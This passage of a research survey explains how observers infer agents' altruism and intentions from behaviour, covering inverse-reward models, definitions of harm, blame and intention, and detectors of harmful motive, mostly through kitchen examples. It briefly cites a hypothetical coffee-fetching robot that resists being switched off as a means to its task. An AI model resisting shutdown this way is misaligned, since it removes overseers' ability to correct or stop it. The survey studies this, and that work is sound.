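Suppose that blocking the pot gains a cook x, compared with the next best thing she could do, and costs her partner h. Blocking is then worth x − λh more to her than not blocking, and the softmax choice rule gives

ln(probability of blocking / probability of not blocking) = β × (x − λh)

In an example with β = 1, a partner loses h = 1 and the cook blocks him 88% of the time. The log-odds are then 2, so the observer knows that x − λ = 2. Infinitely many pairs of x and λ satisfy this equation. The table shows three of them and what each implies for a partner who has more at stake.

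| Explanation | x | λ | Blocks a partner who loses 1 | Blocks a partner who loses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Hostile | 1 | −1 | 88% | 98% |
| Helpful, but needs the pot badly | 3 | 1 | 88% | 50% |

No amount of footage with the first partner will separate these explanations, because they agree about him exactly. A second partner separates them at once, whether he turns up through the ordinary rota or because the observer arranged it. If L₁ and L₂ are the log-odds of blocking the two partners and h₁ and h₂ are their losses, then

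λ = (L₁ − L₂) / (β × (h₂ − h₁))

For the hostile cook, this is (2 − 4) / 2 = −1. The observer doesn't need to know β to get the sign of λ, as long as the cook tends to choose what she prefers.

The observer needs enough data to tell the two cooks apart. Over 100 chances to block the second partner, the selfish cook blocks him about 88 times, give or take 3, and the hostile cook about 98 times. Over 10 chances, the expected counts are roughly 9 and 10, and luck could easily reverse their order.

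The calculation also assumes that the cook has the same attitude to both partners. A cook with x = 2 might be indifferent to the first partner but have a grudge against the second, with λ = −2/3 towards him alone. She blocks the first 88% of the time. Her log-odds of blocking the second are 2 + (2/3) × 3 = 4, so she blocks him 98% of the time. The cook who is hostile to everybody has exactly the same record, so an observer who assumes a single λ would wrongly expect the cook with the grudge to sabotage a newcomer.

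Watching the same partner on days when he has more to lose and days when he has less would avoid this problem, because the comparison would involve only one relationship. The result would still depend on the observer's estimate of how much he loses. If the second partner in the table actually loses 1 rather than 3, the helpful cook would block him 88% of the time, and the observer would conclude that she is selfish.

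### Villin and Dimitrakakis's model

The blocking example takes the partner's loss as known. Villin and Dimitrakakis ask what an observer can recover when every agent's intrinsic reward and altruism level are unknown. For an agent i in a group g of n agents, they define the full reward as

Rᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + (λᵢ / (n − 1)) × Σ rₖ(s, aₖ)

Here rᵢ is the agent's intrinsic reward, and the sum runs over every other agent k in the group. Dividing by n − 1 turns the sum into an average, so λᵢ is the weight on the others' average reward. If one of three cooks in a kitchen has λ = −0.5 and an intrinsic reward of 1, and the other two have rewards of 1 and 0, her full reward is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

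Familiar kinds of game are special cases. If everyone has λ = −1, the full rewards always add up to zero, as in chess. If everyone has λ = n − 1, each agent's full reward is the group's total, so they all want the same thing.

The model assumes that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards, which is more plausible for old colleagues than for strangers. It also assumes that an agent's λ is the same whoever it is with, so it can't represent a grudge against one particular agent. Finally, it assumes that an agent's intrinsic reward may depend on the situation and on its own action, but not directly on what others are doing at that moment. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that this last assumption is not very restrictive, because the description of the situation can include whatever the agents do to each other.

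If the group plays a quantal response equilibrium, the softmax choice rule ties agent i's recorded behaviour to these quantities:

(1/β) × ln πᵢ(a | s) = rᵢ(s, a) + (λᵢ / (n − 1)) × Σ r̄ₖ(s) + γ × E[Vᵢ(s′)] − Vᵢ(s)

r̄ₖ(s) is what agent k earns on average in situation s, Vᵢ(s) is the long-run value of the situation to agent i, and E[Vᵢ(s′)] is the value it can expect after taking action a. The term containing λᵢ is the same for every action the agent could take, so it can't affect the choice directly. An agent's attitude to others shows only in the situations it steers them into. A hostile cook stands by the pot because her colleague will then deliver nothing ten steps later, and that later loss is the h of the blocking example.

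### What a second group adds

With a single group, the observer can't determine the intrinsic rewards even if somebody reveals everyone's λ, because a transformation called potential shaping can change the rewards without changing behaviour. For example, we could alter any reward function by giving the cook a credit of 10 whenever she is at the pot and taking it back when she leaves. With γ = 0.9, this adds 9 for arriving at the pot, subtracts 1 for every step she stays there and subtracts 10 for leaving. Over time, these amounts cancel whatever she does, so she behaves the same with or without them. But an observer who inferred the altered reward function would think that she loved arriving at the pot and hated leaving it.

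The cancellation depends on what tends to follow each action, which depends on the other agents. With a different colleague, the same step towards the pot leads to different situations, so amounts that cancelled before generally won't cancel again. Each new group therefore rules out some reward functions that fitted the old one.

Villin and Dimitrakakis state precisely how different two groups g and g′ must be. For each action a, let Tₐ be the table giving the probability of every next situation when agent i takes that action and the others follow their policies in group g. Tₐ′ is the corresponding table for g′. The observer places them side by side, one row of blocks per action:

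[ I − γTₐ   I − γTₐ′ ]

I is the identity matrix. The resulting matrix has 2|S| columns, where |S| is the number of situations. The condition is that its rank, the number of linearly independent columns, equals 2|S| − 1. This is the highest rank it can have, because adding a constant to the value of every situation never changes behaviour. If agent i's new colleagues act exactly like the old ones, they add no information, because the two halves of the matrix are identical and its rank is at most |S|.

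Their main theorem concerns n + 1 agents, each observed in two groups. The record determines every altruism level exactly, and every intrinsic reward function up to a constant, if and only if the rank condition holds for every agent's pair of groups. The observer needs the same condition to recover the intrinsic rewards even when the altruism levels are known, so keeping the levels secret adds no requirement. One more agent than the group size is enough. For example, if three cooks work in pairs, three shifts give each cook two different partners.

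The proof rules out three changes that might hide an error in λᵢ. A change in agent i's long-run values cannot offset the error, because under the rank condition those values can shift only by a constant, whereas the effect of λᵢ varies with what the other agents earn in each situation. Adjusting agent i's intrinsic reward could hide the error in one group, but the other group would need a different adjustment. Rescaling what the other agents value would change the behaviour predicted for them in their own groups, and the predictions would no longer match their recorded behaviour.

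However, the argument assumes that the other agents earn more reward in some situations than in others. Nobody can harm an agent that values every situation equally, so behaviour towards it carries no information about λ.

The claim about intrinsic rewards also fails when every agent is thoroughly competitive (λ = −1). Suppose the observer adds the same amount d(s) to everyone's intrinsic reward in situation s. Each agent's own reward rises by d(s), but so does the average of the others' rewards, which the agent subtracts. The full rewards therefore stay the same in every group the observer watches. This doesn't prevent the observer from inferring the altruism levels, but it makes it hard to determine what each agent wants for itself.

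The theorem also assumes that the observer knows β and has each agent's exact policy, which would take unlimited data to learn. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the rank condition is hard to check in practice and that an observer usually can't choose who works with whom. They recommend using whatever groups are available and tracking the remaining uncertainty.

### Inferring the policy first

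Their preferred method is Bayesian and has two stages. It begins by estimating, separately for each group, which policies could have produced the record. No rewards come into this stage, which amounts to noting that the cook blocks 88% of the time and how precisely the record supports that figure. The second stage looks for intrinsic rewards and altruism levels under which those policies would be sensible in every group at once. It scores a candidate R by

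P(R | π, β) ∝ P(R) × exp(−c × Δ(π))

where Δ(π), the gap, measures how far the policy π is from sensible behaviour under R, and c sets how strictly the observer expects agents to behave sensibly. The method averages over a range of values for β, so the observer doesn't have to know it.

The version that works best measures the gap as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each agent's policy and the one the softmax choice rule gives, given what the others are doing. This divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The gap for the whole game is the largest total for any agent, summed over all situations.

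In the blocking example, suppose the cook also blocks the second partner 88% of the time. The selfish explanation predicts exactly this, so its gap is 0. The hostile explanation predicts 98%, a gap of 0.13, and the helpful one predicts 50%, a gap of 0.33. If c = 20 and all three explanations started out equally likely, the probabilities become about 93% for selfish, 7% for hostile and 0.1% for helpful.

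Villin and Dimitrakakis also tested a direct method, which computes the quantal response equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and calculates how likely the recorded actions would be under that equilibrium. In their main test, this took 6,200 seconds, compared with 384 for the policy-first method, according to their appendix. The direct method also requires each set of rewards to have a single equilibrium, and the rewards in Chicken, for example, have more than one. The policy-first method avoids this problem by starting from what the agents did.

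Both methods start by treating every altruism level between −5 and 5 as equally likely. A detector that did the same would start by giving every cook a 50% chance of being hostile. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest a starting distribution centred on self-interest where there is evidence for one, which would considerably affect how often the detector wrongly accused people.

### Results in random games

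The main test used randomly generated games with 512 situations and five actions. Three agents from a pool of four played at a time, so there were four possible groups. Each agent had a random altruism level and valued a random selection of actions in particular situations. Every method received 200 demonstrations of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or in equal parts from all four. The table shows the error in the inferred altruism levels, averaged over ten runs and scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

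| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-first, softmax gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Policy-first, best-response gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | – | 3.313 |

The best-response gap measures how much an agent could gain by switching to its best policy. MAMQL and MA-AIRL infer rewards without separating out altruism. The researchers adapted both methods to separate it out, but only for a single group.

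With several groups, the policy-first method's error in estimating λ fell from 0.352 to 0.024, about a fifteenth of its one-group value. Its error for intrinsic rewards fell to about a seventh. These errors are squared, so they look smaller than the typical miss. If a random guess is a uniform draw between −5 and 5, an error of 0.352 means missing λ by about 2.4, and an error of 0.024 means missing it by about 0.6. A miss of 0.6 hardly matters for an agent with a λ of −4, but it could make a mildly hostile agent with a λ of −0.3 look mildly kind.

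The direct method did well with only one group, at 0.059, so the evidence that an observer needs several groups is weaker than the first row suggests. The method may have done well because the simulated agents played the quantal response equilibrium it assumes, which real agents may not do. It was less robust in games with 16 situations and four agents playing at a time from a pool of six, where its errors grew as it received more demonstrations. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest that fitting equilibria becomes harder with more data.

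The smaller games also allowed tests with different numbers of groups. Five of the fifteen possible groups were enough to reduce the policy-first method's errors substantially. Adding more groups while keeping the total number of demonstrations fixed left less data for each, which offset some of the benefit.

Villin and Dimitrakakis's appendix also shows that inference gets harder when agents choose either nearly at random or with complete consistency. Nearly random behaviour contains little information about preferences, and an agent that always picks its preferred option doesn't reveal whether it preferred that option only slightly. Estimates of λ depended more on the method's settings than estimates of intrinsic rewards did, which is a problem because λ is the most important estimate for detecting harmful agents.

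### Results in the kitchen

The second experiment used the simulated kitchen, which has 3,420 possible situations, so the rank condition would require a rank of 6,839. Two of three chefs worked each shift. One valued delivering dishes, another valued cooking and delivering, and the third valued only cooking. All three were slightly antisocial, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. The methods received 1,000 demonstrations, either from a single pair of chefs or from all three pairs.

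Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an artificial partner. They gave it the inferred intrinsic rewards of both chefs and an altruism level λ, which they set to values from −8 to 8, and measured how well the remaining chef did. A partner with a high λ should help the chef, but only if the method has correctly separated what the chef wants from how the chef feels about others.

When the policy-first method inferred rewards from all three pairs' demonstrations, the partner behaved almost exactly like one that knew the true rewards, at every altruism level. The error in the remaining chef's results was 0.025, compared with 0.330 using demonstrations from one pair.

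Partners built from MAMQL's rewards had an error of 0.450, and making them kinder by raising λ didn't improve the chef's results and in some cases worsened them. The partner was trying to give the chef what she wanted, but MAMQL had inferred that incorrectly. If a method infers that a chef who wants to deliver dishes enjoys standing at the counter, a devoted partner will keep her there. A detector that relies on the same inference could flag a colleague as harmful for moving her away.

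A partner that copied the recorded actions was closer to the ideal policy than MAMQL's partner, with an error of 0.188 compared with 0.254, but the chef did worse with the copying partner.

The policy-first method's error for the altruism levels was 0.008. If random guesses again range from −5 to 5, its estimates of a chef's λ were off by roughly 0.26, about the width of the range the chefs' λ values came from. That was accurate enough to build a good partner, because the researchers set the partner's λ themselves, but it may not have been accurate enough to tell slightly hostile chefs from merely selfish ones.

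### From altruism levels to flags

All the agents in these experiments were programs whose rewards had exactly the form the methods assume. The methods were also given the rules of each game, meaning the probability of every next situation after any combination of actions. An observer with camera footage would have to estimate these probabilities, and errors in those estimates would carry over into λ.

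People also learn about each other and change their attitudes. A cook may start blocking her colleague only after he has blocked her, and stop once he stops. A fixed λ would average these periods together and make her look mildly hostile throughout. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave altruism that depends on past events, and agents who are still learning, for future work.

They also don't report how often a detector based on their method would be right. The method produces a range of plausible values of λ for each agent, so an observer could, for example, flag any agent for which 95% of those values are negative. To judge that rule, we would need to know what share of hostile agents and what share of harmless agents it flags. We can't work out either share from an average error, because the average counts estimating −4 as −3 the same as estimating −0.5 as 0.5, and only the second error changes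 whether the agent is flagged.

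## When does harm show a harmful motive?

Harm shows a harmful motive only when the agent acted in order to cause it. An observer can ask what the agent would have done if the other's loss had been certain to happen anyway. A cook who blocks the pot to ruin her colleague's dish has no reason to stand there if the dish will burn anyway, but a cook who needs the pot for her own dish still has a reason to stand there. An inferred reward function helps answer this question, but the answer also depends on what the agent believed its action would do.

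### Four combinations of motive and outcome

A harmful motive is an aim for which another's loss is itself the goal or a chosen means. A harmful outcome is a loss that an agent's action causes to another, whatever the agent wanted. They can combine in four ways:

| | Harmful outcome | Harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful motive | A cook blocks the pot to spoil her colleague's dish, and he serves it late | She blocks the pot, but he has already finished with it |
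| Harmless motive | A doctor prescribes a suitable drug, and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction | The doctor prescribes the drug, and the patient recovers |

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) shows that someone can do the morally preferable thing and still cause harm, using the example of a doctor whose treatment causes an allergic reaction. An observer who flags everyone who causes harm would flag this doctor but miss the cook who meant harm and reached the pot too late to cause it.

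To catch the cook, the observer has to recognise her aim from a plan that didn't work. The softmax choice rule isn't well suited to this, because it treats every mistake as a slip by an agent who knows the value of each action. But people often fail because they haven't thought far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) therefore models the planning itself. The simulated agent looks ahead through a limited number of situations, carries out the best partial plan it has found, and then plans again. The observer keeps a collection of guesses about the agent's goal and current plan, and gives more weight to those that fit each new observation.

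One test of this method used a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key opens one door and then disappears. In one run, the agent needs two keys from the bottom of the maze to reach the blue gem, but it uses its only key on a nearer door and gets stuck. When the agent picks up the key, any of the three gems could still be its goal. The method rules out the red gem when the agent walks past the door leading to it, and identifies the blue gem as the goal when the agent unlocks the wrong door. The agent never gets the blue gem, but its mistake only makes sense if it wanted that gem.

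Eight people also guessed the agent's goal in ten runs, six of which were inefficient or failed. The method's probabilities correlated with their average guesses at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. In a larger test, the method ranked the true gem first in 74% of runs after seeing three quarters of the record. The figure was 87% in a simulated cyberattack with 20 possible goals. But Tan and colleagues studied irreversible failures only in the maze, so the 87% doesn't measure how well the method would recognise an attack that failed.

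### Harm without hostility

Two cooks share a pot, and after using it each can either scrub it or leave it dirty. If both scrub, each gets 3. If only one scrubs, she gets 0 and the other gets 5. If neither scrubs, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which scrubbing is cooperating and leaving the pot dirty is defecting. If a cook also puts a weight of λ on her colleague's payoff, the outcomes are worth the following to her:

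| | Her colleague scrubs | Her colleague doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She scrubs | 3 + 3λ | 0 + 5λ |
| She doesn't | 5 + 0λ | 1 + λ |

When her colleague scrubs, she prefers to defect if 5 > 3 + 3λ, which means λ < 2/3. When he doesn't, she prefers to defect if 1 + λ > 5λ, which means λ < 1/4. Defecting is therefore dominant (better whatever he does) when λ < 1/4.

A cook with λ = 0.2 is mildly altruistic and would give up one point of her own to get her colleague more than five. Yet she always leaves the pot dirty. If he scrubs, she values leaving it dirty at 5 and scrubbing at 3.6. If he doesn't, she values them at 1.2 and 1. If he has the same λ, he leaves it dirty too, and they end up with 1 point each instead of 3. Even counting their concern for each other, each values this outcome at 1.2, compared with 3.6 if both had scrubbed.

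This is counterproductive behaviour, which lowers the group's total payoff or the agent's own, and an agent need not be hostile to do it. An observer who flags only agents with a negative λ will miss it, even with a perfect estimate of λ. If the cooks in this game always pick the better action, one with λ = 0.2 leaves exactly the same record as one with λ = −3. If they follow the softmax choice rule with β = 1, their records differ. Against a colleague who scrubs, a cook with λ = 0.2 defects 80% of the time and one with λ = −0.2 defects 93% of the time. With enough data the observer could tell that only the second is hostile, and would then clear the first, who usually leaves the pot dirty.

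Moving the threshold from 0 to 1/4 wouldn't solve this, because the critical value depends on the payoffs. If the cooks got 2 each instead of 1 when neither scrubs, defecting would be dominant for any λ below 2/3. Altruism too weak to make cooperation dominant can also have odd effects. At the original payoffs, a cook with λ = 0.5 scrubs if her colleague doesn't (2.5 against 1.5) but not if he does (5 against 4.5), so she takes advantage of him only when he is considerate.

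An observer can catch counterproductive behaviour by comparing the group's total payoff with what it would have been had the agent acted differently. Defecting lowers the total by 1 if the colleague cooperates and by 3 if he doesn't. This check would also catch the confused cook who stands by the pot for no reason. But it doesn't reveal the motive, which matters when choosing a remedy. A fine of slightly more than 2 for leaving the pot dirty would make a selfish cook scrub it every time. A cook with λ = −1 gains 5 from defecting whatever her colleague does, so she would pay the fine and keep defecting.

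### When an action counts as harm

So far a loss has just meant a lower payoff, but we wouldn't normally say that someone harms us whenever they could have made us better off and didn't. Beckers and colleagues therefore compare what happened with a default, d, which is the level of utility that the affected person could reasonably expect. An action harms a person if it meets both of these conditions:

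- The outcome's utility for that person is below d.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Suppose a diner decides not to tip a waiter. If waiters there depend on tips, the default includes a tip and the diner harms the waiter, but if nobody expects a tip, the diner only fails to benefit him. The payoffs and causes are the same in both cases. Beckers and colleagues don't give a general rule for choosing the default. They consider this flexibility an advantage because people who disagree about harm are often disagreeing about what someone was entitled to.

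In their main case, a self-driving car finds a stationary vehicle ahead that it would hit within 8 seconds. The car assumes that its driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so it swerves into the safety fence and injures him. Let his utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence, and 0 if it hits the vehicle. If the default utility is 1, the outcome of 0.5 meets the first condition.

The second condition is less obvious, because without the swerve the driver would have been worse off. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that allows an observer to hold some actual facts fixed. The car never hit the stationary vehicle. If we hold that fixed and remove the swerve, the driver is unhurt, so the swerve caused his injury and the car harmed him. For cases like this one, they also define strict harm. An action strictly harms someone only if the alternative wouldn't really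 have been worse for him, and here it would have been. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the harm was justified. The driver may reply that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered round the obstacle. If he is right, that third option would have left him unhurt, and the car strictly harmed him.

Holding facts fixed matters because otherwise nobody could harm a person who was about to suffer something just as bad. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that has to tell a refugee camp from the camp of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. It is trying only to help the refugees but bombs their camp by mistake. The drone harmed the refugees even though they would have died anyway. A finding of harm is therefore compatible with any motive, including a wish to help.

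### Blameworthiness

Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper with Max Kleiman-Weiner, defines how blameworthy an agent is for an outcome by how much the agent could have expected to change it. If the agent did a and could have done a′ instead, the difference this makes to an outcome φ is

δ = max(0, P(φ | a) − P(φ | a′))

The alternative may have been costly, which reduces the blame:

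blameworthiness = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here c is the cost of an action to the agent, and N, which must be larger than any cost, sets how much costs matter. When N is large, cost barely reduces blame. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative. Suppose a cook expects her colleague to be late with probability 0.9 if she blocks the pot and 0.2 if she uses the counter, so δ = 0.7. If using the counter would cost her 2 more than blocking and N = 10, her blameworthiness is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

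Halpern applies the definition to a group of fishermen whose fish stocks will collapse if more than a couple of them overfish. All of them do. Each has a low degree of blameworthiness if he had good reason to think that the others would overfish anyway, because his own restraint would probably have changed nothing. Suppose there are ten fishermen and each thought there was a 5% chance that holding back would save the stocks. If holding back costs nothing, each has a blameworthiness of 0.05, for a total of 0.5. But the group, treated as a single agent, could have prevented the collapse, so its blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern suggests assessing the group as well as its members, but leaves open how to divide the group's blame among them. A detector that examined these fishermen one at a time would find no hostility and very little blame, even though together they caused the collapse.

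Low blameworthiness doesn't rule out a harmful motive either. In another of Halpern's cases, Jones poisons Smith. If he hadn't, a third man would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If we assume the third man was certain to succeed, Smith dies whatever Jones does, so Jones's blameworthiness for the death is 0 even though he intended it.

### Intention

Under Halpern's definition of intention, an agent intends the outcomes that gave it a reason to act. A set of outcomes counts as that reason if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent had those outcomes been the same whatever it did. The set must also be the smallest one that passes this test, which excludes irrelevant outcomes.

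In Halpern's test case, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, Sibella's is worth nothing, and going to jail is worth −200. If he puts the chance of jail at 10%, planting the bomb has an expected value of 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would get 100 by doing nothing, so he wouldn't plant the bomb. He would still plant it if Sibella were going to die anyway, so he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

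Now suppose each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, planting the bomb would still be worth 80, compared with 50 for doing nothing, and the same goes for Sibella. Looking at one victim at a time, we would wrongly conclude that he intends to kill neither. He would do nothing, which would then be worth 100, only if both were going to die anyway. The smallest set therefore contains both deaths, so he intends both.

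The result also depends on which alternatives the observer considers. If a cook uses a pot that her colleague needs, and the observer compares this only with going home, she may simply intend to finish her dish. But if a free pot would serve her equally well, finishing the dish doesn't explain why she took his. If she gains nothing by taking it except delaying her colleague, then by this definition she intends to delay him.

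*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition but finds a fault in its last step. In that step, Halpern goes from what the agent was trying to influence to which result it intended, by picking the best result that the agent thinks possible. The paper considers a program that recommends videos and is rewarded for the time a user spends watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the program but one it can't influence. Halpern's definition wrongly implies that the program intends the watching that happens while the user is asleep, and doesn't intend the watching that its recommendations produce.

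They correct this by asking about particular circumstances as well as particular outcomes. Let π be the policy the agent followed and π̂ one it could have followed instead. The agent intended a set of outcomes Y in circumstances W if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed in W as it would be under π]

and if no smaller Y or W would do. U is the agent's utility, and the expectations use the agent's own picture of the world. When the user is asleep, the program's choice makes no difference, so those circumstances drop out of W. Ward and colleagues prove that, in the agent's own picture of the world, its decision always causes the outcomes it intends. The cook who blocked the pot too late therefore still intended to delay her colleague, because she believed that she was doing so.

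Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition of intention that needs no access to the agent's beliefs or utilities. The observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its behaviour. They apply it to programs trained to play a video game whose aim is to collect a coin. One program had only seen the coin at the far end of a level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, it still carried on to the end, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another program, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end of the level. The two versions of the definition are equivalent if the agent responds optimally to every such change and changes its behaviour only when it strictly gains. Few real agents are that consistent, and an observer with only a recording can't guarantee outcomes. That observer has to use the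 agent's inferred rewards to calculate what it would have done, so errors in those rewards can lead to errors in judging its intentions.

### Ends, means and side effects

An agent can harm someone for the sake of the harm, as a means to something else, or as a side effect that it foresees and accepts. Consider three cooks who keep a colleague from the pot. One wants his dish to fail. Another wants a bonus that she will get only if his dish fails. A third is using the pot to finish her own dish. If blocking takes a little effort, guaranteeing one outcome at a time tells them apart:

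| Her colleague's loss is | If his dish will fail anyway | If she gets what she wants for herself anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Her end | She stops | She continues |
| Her means | She stops | She stops |
| A side effect | She continues | She stops |

Ward and colleagues illustrate a side effect with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car too. He knows the fire will destroy the car but doesn't intend it to, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Their example of an intended means is a robot whose task is to fetch coffee. It intends to get the beans, run the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it could skip any of these steps if the result were guaranteed. Its reward function doesn't include the person at the switch, whom it resists only because they could stop it from fetching the coffee.

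Harm as a means is a serious problem for a detector based on altruism levels. The cook who sabotages her colleague to get the bonus is indifferent to him, so her λ is 0, and an observer who knows about the bonus and flags only negative values will clear her. An observer who doesn't know about the bonus may mistake her behaviour for hostility and infer a negative λ. That observer would then expect her to keep sabotaging her colleague after the bonus scheme ends, when she no longer has a reason to.

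A negative λ doesn't guarantee that harm is intended either. Suppose a cook gains 2 by using a pot and loses 0.5 because the heat is unpleasant. Using the pot blocks a colleague, who loses 1, and her λ towards him is −0.2. Blocking him is therefore worth 2 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 to her. If he were going to lose anyway, she would get only 0.2 by staying away, so she would still use the pot. If her own gain were guaranteed, she would get 2 by staying away, so she would stop. By Ward and colleagues' definition, she intends only her own gain, even though his loss pleases her. An observer looking for agents who are likely to cause trouble later might still want to flag her, since she would block him just to make him lose if doing so reduced her own reward by less than 0.2.

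The law doesn't always excuse side effects. Ward and colleagues cite an example from Hal Ashton, who has written on definitions of intent for algorithms, in which someone bombs a plane to collect insurance on it. The bomber would do this even if the passengers were going to die anyway, so their deaths are a side effect. But the deaths are also practically certain, so Ashton counts them as indirectly intended, which makes the bomber a murderer. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intent, so a detector that uses it would find no intention to kill. Whoever builds the detector has to decide whether to count near-certain side effects as intended.

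The line between means and side effects can also depend on how the observer describes the events. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever diverts it to a side track where it will kill one. The person who pulls the lever doesn't intend that death, since she would pull it even if the man survived. In another version, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. People usually judge pulling the lever less permissible in this version. If the observer models the collision and the man's death as separate events, Halpern's definition implies that she intends the collision but not the death. If the observer models them as one event, she intends his death. Halpern considers the single event appropriate when she can't imagine the trolley hitting him without killing him. By the same reasoning, a saboteur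 could claim that he intended to keep the pot occupied but not to delay anyone's dish.

### Measuring whether behaviour fits an intention to harm

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure how close an agent's policy comes to the one most likely to cause a given event. For each situation s, they calculate the highest and lowest probability of the event that any reasonable policy could achieve, and the probability under the agent's own policy π. The gap between the highest and the lowest is the scope of agency:

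σ(s) = P_max(s) − P_min(s)

The intention quotient gives the position of the agent's policy within that gap:

ρ(s) = (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / (P_max(s) − P_min(s))

If a cook can make a colleague's chance of being late anywhere from 10% to 90%, and her policy makes it 80%, then σ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and ρ = (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.875. For a sequence of situations, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average σ, and average ρ with more weight on situations where the agent had more influence. They report evidence of intentional behaviour if σ is at least 0.5 and ρ is at least 0.75, and evidence of unintentional behaviour if σ is at least 0.5 and ρ is at most 0.25. Otherwise, they look for more evidence.

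One experiment simulates a car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing. The road is slippery, and a parked truck blocks the car's view. The comparison leaves out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because a car that never moves would avoid every collision. In the original accident, the car behaved much like one trying to hit the pedestrian (ρ = 0.73), but by then it could do little to change the outcome (σ = 0.18).

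The researchers then generated similar accidents, varying how slippery the road was and where, how cautiously the pedestrian crossed, and whether the truck was there. They added five at a time until they could reach a verdict or had 100 sequences. With 21 sequences, including the original, the averages for this car over five repetitions were 0.84 for ρ and 0.50 for σ, enough for a finding of intentional behaviour. They also compared three driving policies in the same scenario:

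| Policy | Sequences examined | Intention quotient (ρ) | Scope of agency (σ) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
| 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of unintentional behaviour |

Policy 1 is the car from the original analysis, and its numbers differ slightly because the added accidents are random. The researchers learned little about any of the three policies from the original accident, but they could clearly tell the policies apart using the variations.

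A high intention quotient means that an agent behaves as it would if it wanted the event to happen, even if it acted for another reason. If the kitchen has only one pot, a hurried cook who goes straight to it may delay her colleague as much as anyone could, and so score as high as a hostile cook. Adding situations with a second pot would distinguish the two cooks. The variations in the car experiment changed the road, the view and the pedestrian, but not whether the car had anything to gain by driving fast. A car that ignored pedestrians to save time could presumably score high too. The result for policy 1 is therefore good evidence against an unavoidable accident, but much weaker evidence that the car was aiming for the pedestrian rather than indifferent to him. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because their method doesn't include the agent's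 beliefs.

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes using the same two measures to help determine responsibility when an autonomous system causes unintended harm. For that purpose, it may be enough to know that the system could have avoided the harm and didn't.

### What the observer needs besides the reward

Even a perfectly inferred reward function isn't enough to apply any of these definitions:

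| Judgement | What the observer needs besides the agent's reward function |
|---|---|
| Harm | The other person's utilities, a default, and a causal model of what happened |
| Blameworthiness | The probability of the loss under each action, and a view on how far cost is an excuse |
| Intention | What the agent believed its actions would cause, and the alternatives to compare them with |
| Intention quotient | The agent's policy and a model of its surroundings, but no reward function |

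The agent's beliefs are usually the hardest of these to obtain. Both Halpern and Ward et al. discuss a case by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis wants to kill his uncle and is driving to the uncle's house to do it. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis has a harmful motive and causes the outcome he wanted, but he didn't intend to kill the pedestrian. An observer who had correctly inferred his rewards would see that the collision served them, and would probably conclude, wrongly, that he hit the pedestrian on purpose.

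A cook with a strongly negative λ pours away her colleague's stock, which looks like dishwater. This was sabotage if she knew it was stock, but she was tidying up if she thought it was dishwater. Her reward function and action are the same in both cases, so an observer would need evidence of what she knew, such as whether she had watched him make the stock.

Judging an agent's intention requires knowing what the agent actually believed, but judging blameworthiness may require knowing what the agent should have believed. In Halpern's example, a doctor prescribes a drug to a patient with a heart condition, and the patient dies. The doctor sincerely thought the drug was safe because he was too lazy to read the warning that came with it. Using his own estimate of the risk would make his blameworthiness close to 0, so Halpern uses the estimate the doctor would have made if he had read the warning.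 The record of what the doctor prescribed does not include either estimate.

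## How well do reward-based detectors work on real behaviour?

Reward-based detectors pick out known offenders and unusual behaviour in real records much better than chance. A flag means that an agent resembles past offenders or departs from a usual pattern, but it doesn't show a harmful motive. Studies of drivers estimate how much people care about others, but they do this to predict traffic and don't flag anyone. When offenders are rare, even a fairly accurate detector will flag many more innocent agents than guilty ones.

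### Russian trolls on Twitter

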